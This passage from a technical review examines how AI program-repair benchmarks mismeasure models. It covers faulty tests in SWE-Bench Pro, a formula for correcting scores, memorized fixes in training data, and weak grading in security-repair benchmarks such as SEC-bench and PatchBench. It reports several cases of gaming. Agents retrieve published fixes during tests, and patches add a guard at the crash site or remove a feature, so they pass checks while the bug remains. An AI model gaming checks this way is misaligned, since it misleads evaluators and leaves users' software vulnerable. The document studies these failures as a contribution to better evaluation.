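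Scale AI does not appear to have answered any of these audits. According to the notes in the *SWE-Bench Pro* code repository, it removed some tests on 9 February 2026, two weeks before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. These tests were either outdated, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, or had never been meant for inclusion. In October 2026, Scale Labs still presented the tests as human-verified and did not mention OpenAI's retraction.

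### Why the audits disagree about the commoner error

| Audit | What the auditors examined | Faults that harm correct patches | Lenient tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed | Nearly all of the 82 flawed tasks | Not counted |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 of 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, chosen by a filter | 23% to 25% of the public set | 4% to 9% of the public set |
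| Gabor, February 2026 | 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Found in some tasks | The commonest fault |
| Datacurve, May 2026 | Patches for 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 24% of correct patches rejected | 8.5% of wrong patches accepted |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI's February sample contained only tasks that a model often failed, and a lenient test seldom causes a failure. The July filter covered every task but relied on records of failed attempts, so it probably missed many lenient tests too. The PatchDiff and SWE-ABS studies examined only patches that had passed, so they tended to miss tests that were too strict. Gabor took tasks at random and asked directly about coverage, which made lenient tests much easier to find.

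The auditors also counted different things. Gabor counted tasks with faulty tests, while Datacurve counted patches that the tests misjudged. These counts can differ because a lenient test misjudges a patch only when an agent submits a wrong one, whereas a test that requires an unstated function name rejects almost every correct patch.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. In 40 of them the tests are so lenient that every patch passes, in 20 they are so strict that every patch fails, and in the other 40 they are accurate. An agent that writes a correct patch for 80% of the tasks in each group would have 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections. An agent that writes a correct patch for only 30% would have 28 false acceptances and 6 false rejections. The stronger agent has more false rejections than false acceptances, even though lenient tests are twice as common as strict ones.

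The audits of SWE-Bench Pro are therefore compatible. Lenient tests may well be the more common fault in the benchmark's tasks, as Gabor found, while false rejections are the more common error for today's strong agents, as Datacurve found. This also helps explain why researchers focused on false acceptances when repair tools were weak and began to worry about false rejections only when agents improved.

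### Correcting a score for both errors

Auditors who look only at failed patches can only raise a tool's score, and those who look only at passing patches can only lower it. A fair correction needs both error rates. Let

- t be the true success rate, the share of tasks for which the tool writes a correct patch
- a be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that pass
- b be the false rejection rate, the share of correct patches that fail
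- p be the observed score.

Two groups of patches pass: the correct ones that the tests do not reject, and the wrong ones that they accept. So

p = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a.

Collecting the terms in t gives p = a + t(1 − a − b), and therefore

t = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

If the tests accept 10% of wrong patches (a = 0.10) and reject 20% of correct ones (b = 0.20), an observed score of 0.60 implies a true rate of 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. For example, if a tool writes correct patches for 500 of 700 tasks, the tests accept 400 of those and 20 of the 200 wrong patches, which gives 420 of 700, or 60%.

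The table shows the true rate behind a score of 60% for several pairs of error rates. The last row uses Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro.

| False acceptance rate (a) | False rejection rate (b) | True rate when the score is 60% | Score of a tool that is always wrong | Score of a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 56% | 10% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 75% | 0% | 80% |
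| 0.10 | 0.20 | 71% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.085 | 0.24 | 76% | 8.5% | 76% |

The two errors narrow the range of scores. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, all scores lie between 10% and 80%, and a real improvement of 10 points appears as 7. The score equals the true rate t only when t = a/(a + b), which is one third here. It is too high for tools below that level and too low for tools above it.

The rate a is easy to confuse with the figures from the earlier audits. The PatchDiff and SWE-ABS studies measured the share of passing patches that were wrong, while a is the share of wrong patches that pass. If w is the share of passing patches that are wrong, then p(1 − w) of all patches both pass and are correct. These are the correct patches that escaped rejection, so

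t = p(1 − w) / (1 − b).

A score of 60% would fall to 53% after correction if 11% of the passing patches were wrong, as in the PatchDiff estimate, and the tests never rejected correct patches. If the tests also rejected 16.4% of correct patches, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, the corrected score would be 64%. With the SWE-ABS figure of 19.8% in place of 11%, the corrected scores would be 48% and 58%. The two errors partly cancel, so a raw score can be closer to the truth than one corrected for only one of them.

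These calculations are rough because they assume that the flawed tasks are as easy as the others and that their tests reject every correct patch. The value of w also depends on who judges correctness. METR found that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the passing patches it studied, so w would be far higher if only patches they would merge counted as correct.

When every tool faces the same error rates, the formula changes the scores but keeps the order. Terminal-Bench fits this pattern. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released a corrected version (*Benchmarks as Software*). The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The repairs also kept the benchmark in use, whereas OpenAI did not try to repair either of the two benchmarks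 it abandoned.

Error rates can differ between tools, however, and this can change their ranking. The SWE-ABS tests moved the top agent to fifth place because they exposed more wrong patches from some agents than from others. False rejection rates can differ too. Suppose two tools both score 60% with a = 0.10, but the tests reject 20% of the first tool's correct patches and only 5% of the second's, because the second tends to reproduce the developers' own fixes. The true rates are then 71% for the first tool and 59% for the second.

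The top score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, suggests that such differences are real. With Datacurve's error rates, a perfect tool would score only 76%, and the formula gives the top-scoring model an impossible true rate of 106%. OpenAI's audit leads to a similar contradiction. The model passed 587 of the 731 tasks, but the engineers labelled only 551 as sound or merely too lenient. If their labels are right, the model passed at least 36 tasks with faults that should have made a correct patch likely to fail. By the agents' labels, it passed at least 26 such tasks.

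Some of these tasks may have been unfair but still solvable, since an agent can sometimes guess an expected name from the surrounding code. Other passes may have come from copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's audit, after finding that some models had taken the solution from the project's commit history. A model that memorized the developers' fix during training can also pass a test that would reject any other correct patch.

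## Repairs remembered from training data

It is hard to prove whether a model remembered a fix, because companies seldom disclose their training data and a correct patch looks the same whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

### How fixes get into training data

Most repair benchmarks take their bugs from popular open-source projects, and model developers train on the same public code. The training data can therefore include the answers even if it excludes the benchmark's own files. Code datasets usually contain each project as it stood shortly before the collection date, including every fix that the project had adopted and kept. Django's code from 2024, for example, includes the repaired version of a function that an agent has to repair in a task based on the 2019 code. Release notes, issue discussions, blog posts and other users' copies of the project spread the same information.

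*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between six benchmarks and The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, which includes code up to September 2023.

| Benchmark | Language | Projects in The Stack v2 | Fixes in The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 100% | 78.9% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 100% | 67.0% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 85.2% | 77.0% |
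| Defects4J | Java | 100% | 71.8% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 97.8% | 78.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java tasks) | Java | 100% | 62.4% |

These figures show exposure. A model may still retain nothing of a fix that it saw once among billions of lines.

### Likelihood and n-gram tests

One way to look for memorization is to measure how predictable the repaired code is to a model. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine openly available models. It compared the fixed files from five benchmarks with files from 2024 GitHub projects that were probably not in the models' training data.

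A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The **negative log-likelihood** of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. A low average over a file means the file was predictable to the model. An average of 0.15 means a typical probability of about 86% per token, and 0.85 means about 43%. The second measure, **5-gram accuracy**, is the share of tested positions at which the model's next five tokens match the file exactly.

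| Model | Likelihood measure: Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java projects | 5-gram accuracy: Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |

GitBug-Java is a set of Java bugs from 2023, designed to avoid leaked data. CodeGen, the oldest model, had clearly memorized Defects4J. Given the start of a function from the fixed file for the bug Lang-39, it continued the function word for word, including the developers' comments. Ramos and colleagues saw limited signs of memorization in the newer Llama models. But on the likelihood measure, Defects4J was still about twice as predictable as new Java code for Llama 3.1 70B, so that model's result is less reassuring than the comparison with GitBug-Java suggests.

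Both tests assume that the comparison files differ from the benchmark only in being new, which CodeGen's results show is not quite true. CodeGen's training data ended in 2022, before the GitBug-Java fixes existed, yet it predicted those files much better than the new projects. So some of the gap must come from older code in the same files or from the kind of project.

The tests also score whole files, but a fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model trained only on the buggy version would score almost as well as one trained on the repair. The 5-gram accuracy test can also miss memorized text, since one unexpected line break spoils an otherwise exact match. Likelihood tests need the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models generally withhold.

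Wu, He and colleagues tried four likelihood-based methods on three models whose training data they knew. The methods were fairly good at recognising which projects were in that data, but little better than chance at recognising which individual fixes were.

### Checking the project and the fix separately

BenchChecker, which Wu, He and colleagues built, needs only a model's text output and the project's public history. It checks the project and the fix separately.

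1. It finds fragments of code that recur within the project, because models memorise repeated text best. It splits each fragment into an opening and a target word, preferring words that are rare in other projects and hard to guess from the opening.
2. It has the model continue each opening many times and counts a hit if the target word appears.
3. It calculates how likely so many hits would be if the model had never seen the project.
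4. It looks for the fix in the last version of the project before the model's training data ended. If every part of the fix has a close match there, it marks the task as contaminated. If the match is unclear, it puts the later code in place of the fix and runs the task's tests.

For step 3, let n be the number of openings, k the number of hits and P₀ the chance of a hit on an unseen project. The probability of at least k hits is

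p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

If P₀ is 0.1 and the model gets 6 hits in 20, p is about 1.1%, so the model has probably seen the project. The actual tool also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. The formula assumes independent trials, but fragments from one project are only roughly independent, so the tool removes near-duplicates.

On the three models with known training data, the tool gave a contaminated task a higher contamination score than a clean one about nine times in ten. It marked at most about 10% of clean tasks as contaminated. It mainly misses fixes that appeared in an older copy of the project but were gone by the final version. These made up about 3% of the Python fixes and 10% to 12% of the Java ones. The tool also does not account for what a model could learn from issue discussions and release notes.

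Wu, He and colleagues then applied the tool to leaderboard entries on SWE-bench Verified. Step 3 indicated that every closed model had been exposed to all 12 projects, so step 4 alone separated contaminated tasks from clean ones. Step 4 uses the project's history and the model's cutoff date, without querying the model. For models with no published cutoff, the researchers assumed a date three months before release. "Contaminated" therefore means that the model had probably been exposed to the fix, whether or not it remembered it.

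| Model | Released | Score on all 500 tasks | Score on tasks marked clean | Fall in points | Fall relative to the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 9.3 | 13.7% |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |

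Wu, He and colleagues concluded from the last column that newer models generalise much better. The drop in points supports this less strongly, because GPT-4 and o3 lost almost the same number. Much of the apparent improvement comes from dividing similar losses by higher scores.

Most of the fixes are older than the models' training data, so a task is usually clean because developers later removed or rewrote its fix, and such tasks may also be harder than the rest. Tasks that engineers expected to take one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of Claude 4's clean set. Comparing tasks of similar difficulty helps but leaves few to compare. The leading agent solved 19 of the 42 one-to-four-hour tasks, including 9 of the 25 clean ones. At its rate on all 42, it would have solved about 11 of the 25, so the relative fall of 20% amounts to about two tasks.

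### Asking a model for the fix

A more direct test is to prompt a model to reproduce a fix from memory and compare its answer with the reference patch. A match is weak evidence of memorization by itself, because a model can often work out a short fix from the bug report. A model can also memorize the idea of a fix and write it differently, so a mismatch is only weak evidence against memorization.

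OpenAI looked for details that a model could not easily have worked out. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it used GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit these details, and could change its approach after each answer or supply the opening words of a reply. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each answer contained, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts.

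All three models reproduced details of fixes:

- Gemini received only a task's identifier and a request for the text and the patch. It returned the corrected pattern for checking Django usernames, with the right file and line numbers.
- Claude named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed. It also quoted the deleted code and the comment above it word for word.
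- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from a Django issue about logging in without a username. It gave the exact condition that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`.

A model can recall the text of a fix and still produce a wrong patch. OpenAI describes the third answer, from GPT-5.2, as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition too early. The developers' check comes after the function looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's check comes before that step, so it would have rejected everyone who logged in that way.

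These examples show that models from three companies had trained on some of the benchmark's fixes. OpenAI did not publish the number of strongly contaminated tasks, so the probe does not show how much remembering fixes raised the scores. The probe also cannot rule out contamination, because a model that recalls no fixes in conversation might recall them when given the surrounding code.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. People split each issue into pieces and showed them to the model from vaguest to most specific, without any code. After each round they checked whether the model had supplied facts not yet given. Every model showed some task-specific recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where the model named the right file or function, which it could have guessed. The test included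 no newer tasks for comparison, which would have shown how often models guess correctly.

Memory matters most when a test requires something the issue does not mention. One Django task requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, which its description does not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on this task that such a parameter had been "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and OpenAI found that the model had information from the release notes. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed. BenchChecker would not detect this kind of leak, since the information came from release notes and not from code.

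### Rewriting known bugs

If a model relies on memory, changing how a familiar bug looks should reduce its success. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Defects4J and GitBug-Java in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They renamed functions and variables with synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, swapped the branches of `if` statements and made similar changes that did not affect the program's behaviour. Each model received the faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and the error output, ten times for the original version and ten for the rewritten one. An attempt succeeded if at least one suggested patch passed all the tests.

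The table gives the average success rate on bugs that the model had solved at least once in their original form.

| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% (409 bugs) | 72.4% | 68.1% (37 bugs) | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% (349 bugs) | 61.9% | 50.6% (17 bugs) | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% (279 bugs) | 51.4% | 55.3% (15 bugs) | 46.7% |

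Four smaller open models also did worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs. Llama 3.1 8B fell furthest, from 35.1% to 19.1%.

The choice of bugs exaggerates these falls. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug on each try. In ten tries it will fix about 65% of such bugs at least once, and on those its success rate will average 15%. If it tried the same bugs again, unchanged, its success rate would fall back to about 10%. Part of the fall for weak models is therefore probably due to chance. The effect is smaller for strong models, and running the original bugs a second time would measure it. *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair* (2024) also started from bugs that each model had already repaired, because a bug that a model fails to repair both before and after a change doesn't help measure the change's effect.

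The steadier results on GitBug-Java fit the idea that models remember Defects4J. But the GitBug-Java bugs date from January to October 2023, and according to the paper, the three models' training data ends in October or November of that year. The models could have seen the fixes, though probably fewer copies of them than of the Defects4J fixes. The sets of 15 to 37 bugs are also too small to rule out a modest fall.

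De Koning and colleagues compared the falls with the likelihood measure for the four open models and found the largest falls among the most familiar fifth of the bugs. The correlations were modest, between 0.17 and 0.40, and cover only the more familiar half of the bugs. For three of the models, the falls grew again among the least familiar bugs, where memory is an unlikely cause and the models were probably easily confused.

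### Separating memory from robustness

Chen and colleagues' separate results for four kinds of change show that rewriting a benchmark tests memory and robustness at the same time. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified after each kind of change.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
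| Renamed files, classes and functions | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered definitions | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewrote code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue made little difference, so the models were not relying on its exact text. Renaming hurt performance the most. It removes familiar names, but it can also remove meaning. For example, the tool can turn Django's `QuerySet`, a set of results from a database query, into `LedgerSuite`. Even a person who had never seen Django would take longer to find the query code under that name.

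In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times. It had evidently used its knowledge of the project's layout to find the bug, which is different from remembering the fix. That knowledge would help a developer who uses the agent on Django, but not one who uses it on a private codebase.

The two effects can be separated by making the same changes to tasks that the model cannot have seen. The fall on new tasks measures sensitivity to rewriting alone, and the fall on old tasks measures both, so

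effect of memory = fall on old tasks − fall on new tasks.

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. Its success rate was 17.27% both before and after rewriting, whereas its rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by 11.2 points. Taken literally, this result attributes the whole fall to memory, but the model solved only 19 of the new tasks. Losing the same proportion as on the old benchmark, about a quarter, would have meant four or five fewer successes, a difference that a single comparison could easily miss. The formula also assumes that rewriting makes old and new tasks harder to the same degree. A stronger test would use several hundred new tasks, several models, and projects similar to those in the old set.

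### New, altered and private tasks

The simplest remedy is to use bugs fixed after a model's training data ended. GitBug-Java and ConDefects, a 2024 dataset for locating and repairing bugs, were early attempts, but a fixed set soon becomes outdated. Every bug in GitBug-Java now predates the training cutoff of every current model. SWE-bench Live keeps collecting recent GitHub issues, with a working environment for each. SWE-rebench (2025) also collects dated tasks automatically, and marks in its results which models were released after the tasks.

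A model can score lower on new tasks for reasons other than memory because, as Wu, Feng and colleagues point out, changing the benchmark also changes the tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the new tasks, a gap of 29.5 points, while rewriting the old tasks lowered its score by only 11.2 points. The difference may be partly due to memory that survives rewriting, but the new tasks are probably harder as well. A better test would compare tasks from the same collection dated just before and just after a model's training cutoff, since those should be similar in other respects.

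Benchmarks can keep using old bugs if they alter the tasks. Chen and colleagues generate different versions of a project from random seeds, so that there is no single rewritten copy to memorise. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 25% of agents' patches for security bugs closely resembled the developers' own, and it moved old vulnerabilities into newer code. Every alteration needs checking, because a rewritten project that has lost the bug, or gained another, is a different task.

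Agents have also sometimes found the published fix during the test, and graders now screen for this. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, for example, describes a benchmark that gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use. Such controls do not remove what a model learned before the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision that repaired or retired 480 of the original's 731 public tasks, blocks retrieval during the test, but its fixes are public and older than the models it evaluates. OpenAI's probe found that contamination was rarer and milder in the original SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

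OpenAI also recommends password protection for published benchmarks and strict use of canary strings, unique markers that help model developers identify files to leave out of their training data. These measures protect the benchmark's own files but not the same fixes in the projects' public code, which carries no marker.

Only tasks whose code and fixes have never been public avoid that problem. They cost more, because experts have to write them or a company has to license private code, and they stay private only if the companies whose models are tested do not train on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the 858 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Scale AI withholds have the same faulty tests that an audit found in the public set.

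## Benchmarks for repairing security vulnerabilities

A security vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose, so its patch has to withstand inputs that nobody has tried yet. But most vulnerability repair benchmarks have tested each patch mainly against one input, the proof of concept that came with the bug.

### The usual check

Most of these benchmarks use programs in C and C++, where faulty code can read or write outside its own memory without any visible sign. A **sanitizer** adds a check to each memory access during compilation. If an access is illegal when the program runs, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the error. To grade a patch, the benchmark compiles the patched program with a sanitizer and runs it on the proof-of-concept input, and the patch passes if the sanitizer reports nothing.

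Meta (2025), in its announcement of a benchmark called AutoPatchBench, gives a simple example of a vulnerability. A function copies a piece of text into a space of eight characters, whatever the length of the text, and then prints it. Suppose the proof-of-concept input is 20 letters long, and consider three patches:

- Patch D copies at most seven characters and adds the zero that marks the end of a text in C.
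- Patch E returns at once, without copying or printing anything.
- Patch F returns at once if the text has exactly 20 letters.

All three patches pass the usual check. Patch D is the repair that Meta suggests. Patch E removes the feature, and Patch F still lets a 21-letter text overflow the space. Even Patch D changes the output, because the function now shortens long texts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the program is for, and the sanitizer doesn't test for that.

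*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark that uses this check. Lee, Zhang and colleagues narrowed 38,201 entries in a public vulnerability database to 898 candidates. AI agents then tried to compile each program, reproduce the crash and isolate a working fix, and succeeded for 200. The benchmark has since grown to 300 tasks. An agent being tested passes a task if its patch applies, the program compiles and the input that caused the crash no longer triggers a sanitizer report.

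Lee and colleagues checked the reference patches by hand, partly to make sure that none simply removed the vulnerable code. The agents' patches are not checked for this during grading, nor are they run against the project's own tests. In 2025 the best agent passed 34.0% of the tasks. In 2026, Shen and colleagues, who built PatchBench, ran OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6 Sol and a budget of up to $5 per task, and it passed 97.3%. Scores this high can hardly be used to rank the leading agents, and the grading is too weak to show that they have mastered repairing vulnerabilities.

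### Adding the project's own tests

A stricter check also runs the project's existing tests, which would catch Patch E if any of them examined the printed text. PatchAgent, a 2025 repair tool with its own set of 178 vulnerabilities, uses this check. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many wrong patches still pass it.

Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a new test based on the proof-of-concept input. The original input shows only whether the program crashes, but the new test also specifies what the program should do. Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests from 20 projects. They ran PatchAgent and two other tools on these vulnerabilities, using two models with each tool and five attempts per bug. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the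 developers' new test. With Claude Sonnet 4, PatchAgent's success rate fell from 83.5% to 50.1% when patches also had to pass the new test.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, but a faulty check of the argument types sent it to code meant for two strings, and the interpreter crashed. The developers corrected the check. A repair tool instead made that code raise an error if either argument was not a string. Its patch stopped the crash and passed every existing test, but PHP allows a number and a string in the same call, so the patch made a valid call fail.

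The 42.3% probably includes some correct patches, since many of the new tests require the exact wording of error messages. The tests also miss some errors. Yu and colleagues compared the 1,702 passing patches with the developers' fixes and found that 172 (10%) merely bypassed a check in the program. They judged another 74% equivalent to the developers' fixes, and the rest correct but slower or less clear.

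The failures were concentrated in certain bugs. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the tools produced patches that passed the usual checks, but none that passed the new test. Null-pointer errors and buffer overflows had high failure rates, perhaps because each has a standard fix that a model can add without finding the cause.

### Fuzzing the patched program

**Fuzzing** means running a program on a very large number of automatically varied inputs and recording those that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and the ARVO dataset collects vulnerabilities that the service has found. AutoPatchBench asks for patches to 136 of these vulnerabilities and also uses fuzzing to grade the patches.

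A patch first has to compile and stop the original crash. The grader then fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes. Patches that pass go through differential testing against the developers' fix. A debugger pauses both versions of the program in a function on the path to the patched code, and the grader compares the function's arguments, return values and local variables.

Meta tried a simple repair tool with several models on the 113 easier tasks. The tool stopped the crash on about 60% of them, but its patches passed every check on only 5% to 11%. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 61.1% and 5.3%. These models are old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents, but the way the tool produced wrong patches is still relevant. When Meta let a model retry after a failure, the model more often removed or altered code so that the crash could not occur, leaving the cause in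 place.

Security experts then read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing.

| | Differential testing accepted | Differential testing rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judged correct | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Experts judged wrong | 7 | 32 | 39 |

Ten minutes of fuzzing had let through 39 wrong patches. Differential testing rejected 32 of them (82%) and accepted all five correct patches. Seven of the 12 patches it accepted were still wrong, because so few were correct to begin with. Five correct patches are too few to show how often the method rejects correct ones, but Shen and colleagues expect it to reject some, since two programs can reach the same result with different local variables.

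### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of automatic vulnerability repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the American defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on C and Java projects in which the organisers had placed 63 vulnerabilities. Most of these were newly written so that no model could have seen the fix. The systems had to find the bugs as well as repair them. The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all the teams, which is a stronger check than testing it against a single input.

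Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. Several of them had built the winning system, Atlantis, but they worked from the organisers' records. In their laboratory, they also ran two general repair agents on the same 63 vulnerabilities and gave them the crashing inputs. Two experts reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks (compiling, stopping the crash and passing the project's tests).

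| System | Setting | Patches judged | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | Competition | 11 | 0 |
| Atlantis | Competition | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Buttercup | Competition | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| Claude Code | Laboratory | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | Laboratory | 57 | 26 (46%) |
| RoboDuck | Competition | 63 | 43 (68%) |
| FuzzingBrain | Competition | 60 | 46 (77%) |

Shen and colleagues cite this study as finding that 16% to 38% of patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The 38% is Claude Code's rate in the laboratory, and it fits that description. The 16% is the share of Atlantis's submissions that the competition judged wrong. Atlantis had checked those patches itself, but some may have failed the organisers' automatic checks, for example on another team's crashing input. The laboratory results alone range from 38% to 46%.

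Competition strategy affected the other rates. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two projects, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. The scoring rules did little to discourage this, since a team lost only about 6% of its points on a project if half its submissions there were wrong. Artiphishell fuzzed each patch for five minutes before submitting it, and all 11 were correct, but a system with a 16% error rate would also get 11 patches right about one time in seven.

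The automatic checks missed errors in the patches from the laboratory. For several bugs that made a program run forever, the agents set a fixed limit on repetitions but left the endless loop in place. A patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. A patch to a program that unpacks archives was meant to block links to forbidden folders, but it also rewrote harmless links.

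### A guard where the program crashed

CVE-2022-1276, one of the SEC-bench tasks, illustrates the most common mistake. It is a vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates source code into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then executes.

When a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler leaves each in its own storage slot. With 15 or more, it should pack them into one array and store that. The virtual machine counts the arguments and, if there are at least 15, reads the first slot as an array.

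The bug affected assignments such as replacing part of a text, where a keyword argument and the assigned value take up slots alongside the ordinary arguments. With 13 ordinary arguments, the total is 15, and the compiler should pack the arguments into an array. One line of the compiler used 14 as the limit, so it left 13 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory that did not belong to it. The sanitizer reported the error in the virtual machine, long after the compiler had made the mistake.

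The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first slot held an array. Its patch passed, but the arguments were still unpacked.

| Assignment with 13 ordinary arguments | No patch | Agent's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original input, which changes part of a text | Illegal read | No crash | Arguments read correctly |
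| A similar assignment to part of an array | Illegal read | Illegal read | Arguments read correctly |
| A text assignment whose first argument happens to be an array | Wrong arguments, no crash | Wrong arguments, no crash | Arguments read correctly |

The second input still works as an attack because the agent did not change another routine in the virtual machine that reads the arguments. The third passes the agent's check because the first slot contains an array. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole list of arguments and computes an answer from the wrong data. No sanitizer can detect this, because every memory access is legal.

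When a program crashes, the sanitizer prints the crash stack, the chain of functions that were running. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of Codex's SEC-bench patches changed a function on the crash stack. For 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers' fix was outside the crash stack, yet on those tasks 64% of Codex's patches changed a function on it and still passed. Some of those patches may have been good repairs at a different place, but testing with the single input could not distinguish them from guards like the one in mruby.

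### How PatchBench selects and changes its bugs

Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench so that following the crash stack would not lead to the fix and remembering the developers' patch would not be enough to pass. They prepared its 213 tasks from ARVO bugs in 32 C and C++ projects.

1. They identified the functions that the developers' patch changed or affected.
2. They ran the proof-of-concept input and recorded two lists of functions: those running when the program first reached a patched function, and those on the crash stack. They kept only bugs whose patched functions were missing from the crash stack and whose two lists had little in common.
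3. They moved the bug into newer code. Reversing the developers' patch gives an edit that puts the bug back. A search through the project's history found the newest version in which that edit still worked, the input caused the same error and the old fix removed it.
4. They rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did, so that the developers' patch no longer fitted.
5. They wrote a reference patch by hand, starting from the developers' fix. They dropped the task if that fix missed the cause, and removed any unrelated changes.
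6. They kept only projects with a working fuzzer and at least one test that passed with the reference patch in place.

Similarity in step 2 is the number of functions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose the crash stack for a simplified mruby contained `main`, `run`, `execute` and `get_args`, and the other list contained `main`, `compile` and `gen_assignment`. They share one function out of six, so the similarity is 1/6. Shen and colleagues accepted bugs with a similarity of up to 1/2.

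The fifth step was necessary. For a bug in Skia, a graphics library, the change that ARVO recorded as the fix only altered how the fuzzer's input was translated into commands, so the original input no longer triggered the overflow but the faulty code was unchanged.

### One security check and three semantic checks

PatchBench collects its test inputs by running two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. The first starts from the proof-of-concept input and follows its path through the program before branching off, so its inputs stay close to the vulnerability. The second explores the program broadly. The first found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug and the second found only 4, which suggests that the broad fuzzing in AutoPatchBench seldom tests the vulnerability thoroughly.

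Let P be the vulnerable program, r the reference patch and p the agent's patch. The grader sorts the inputs into two groups:

- C contains the inputs that trigger the error in P but not in P + r.
- B contains the inputs that trigger no error in either.

The security check runs P + p on every input in C. If any input triggers a sanitizer error, the patch fails. The patched program may reject these inputs or process them normally.

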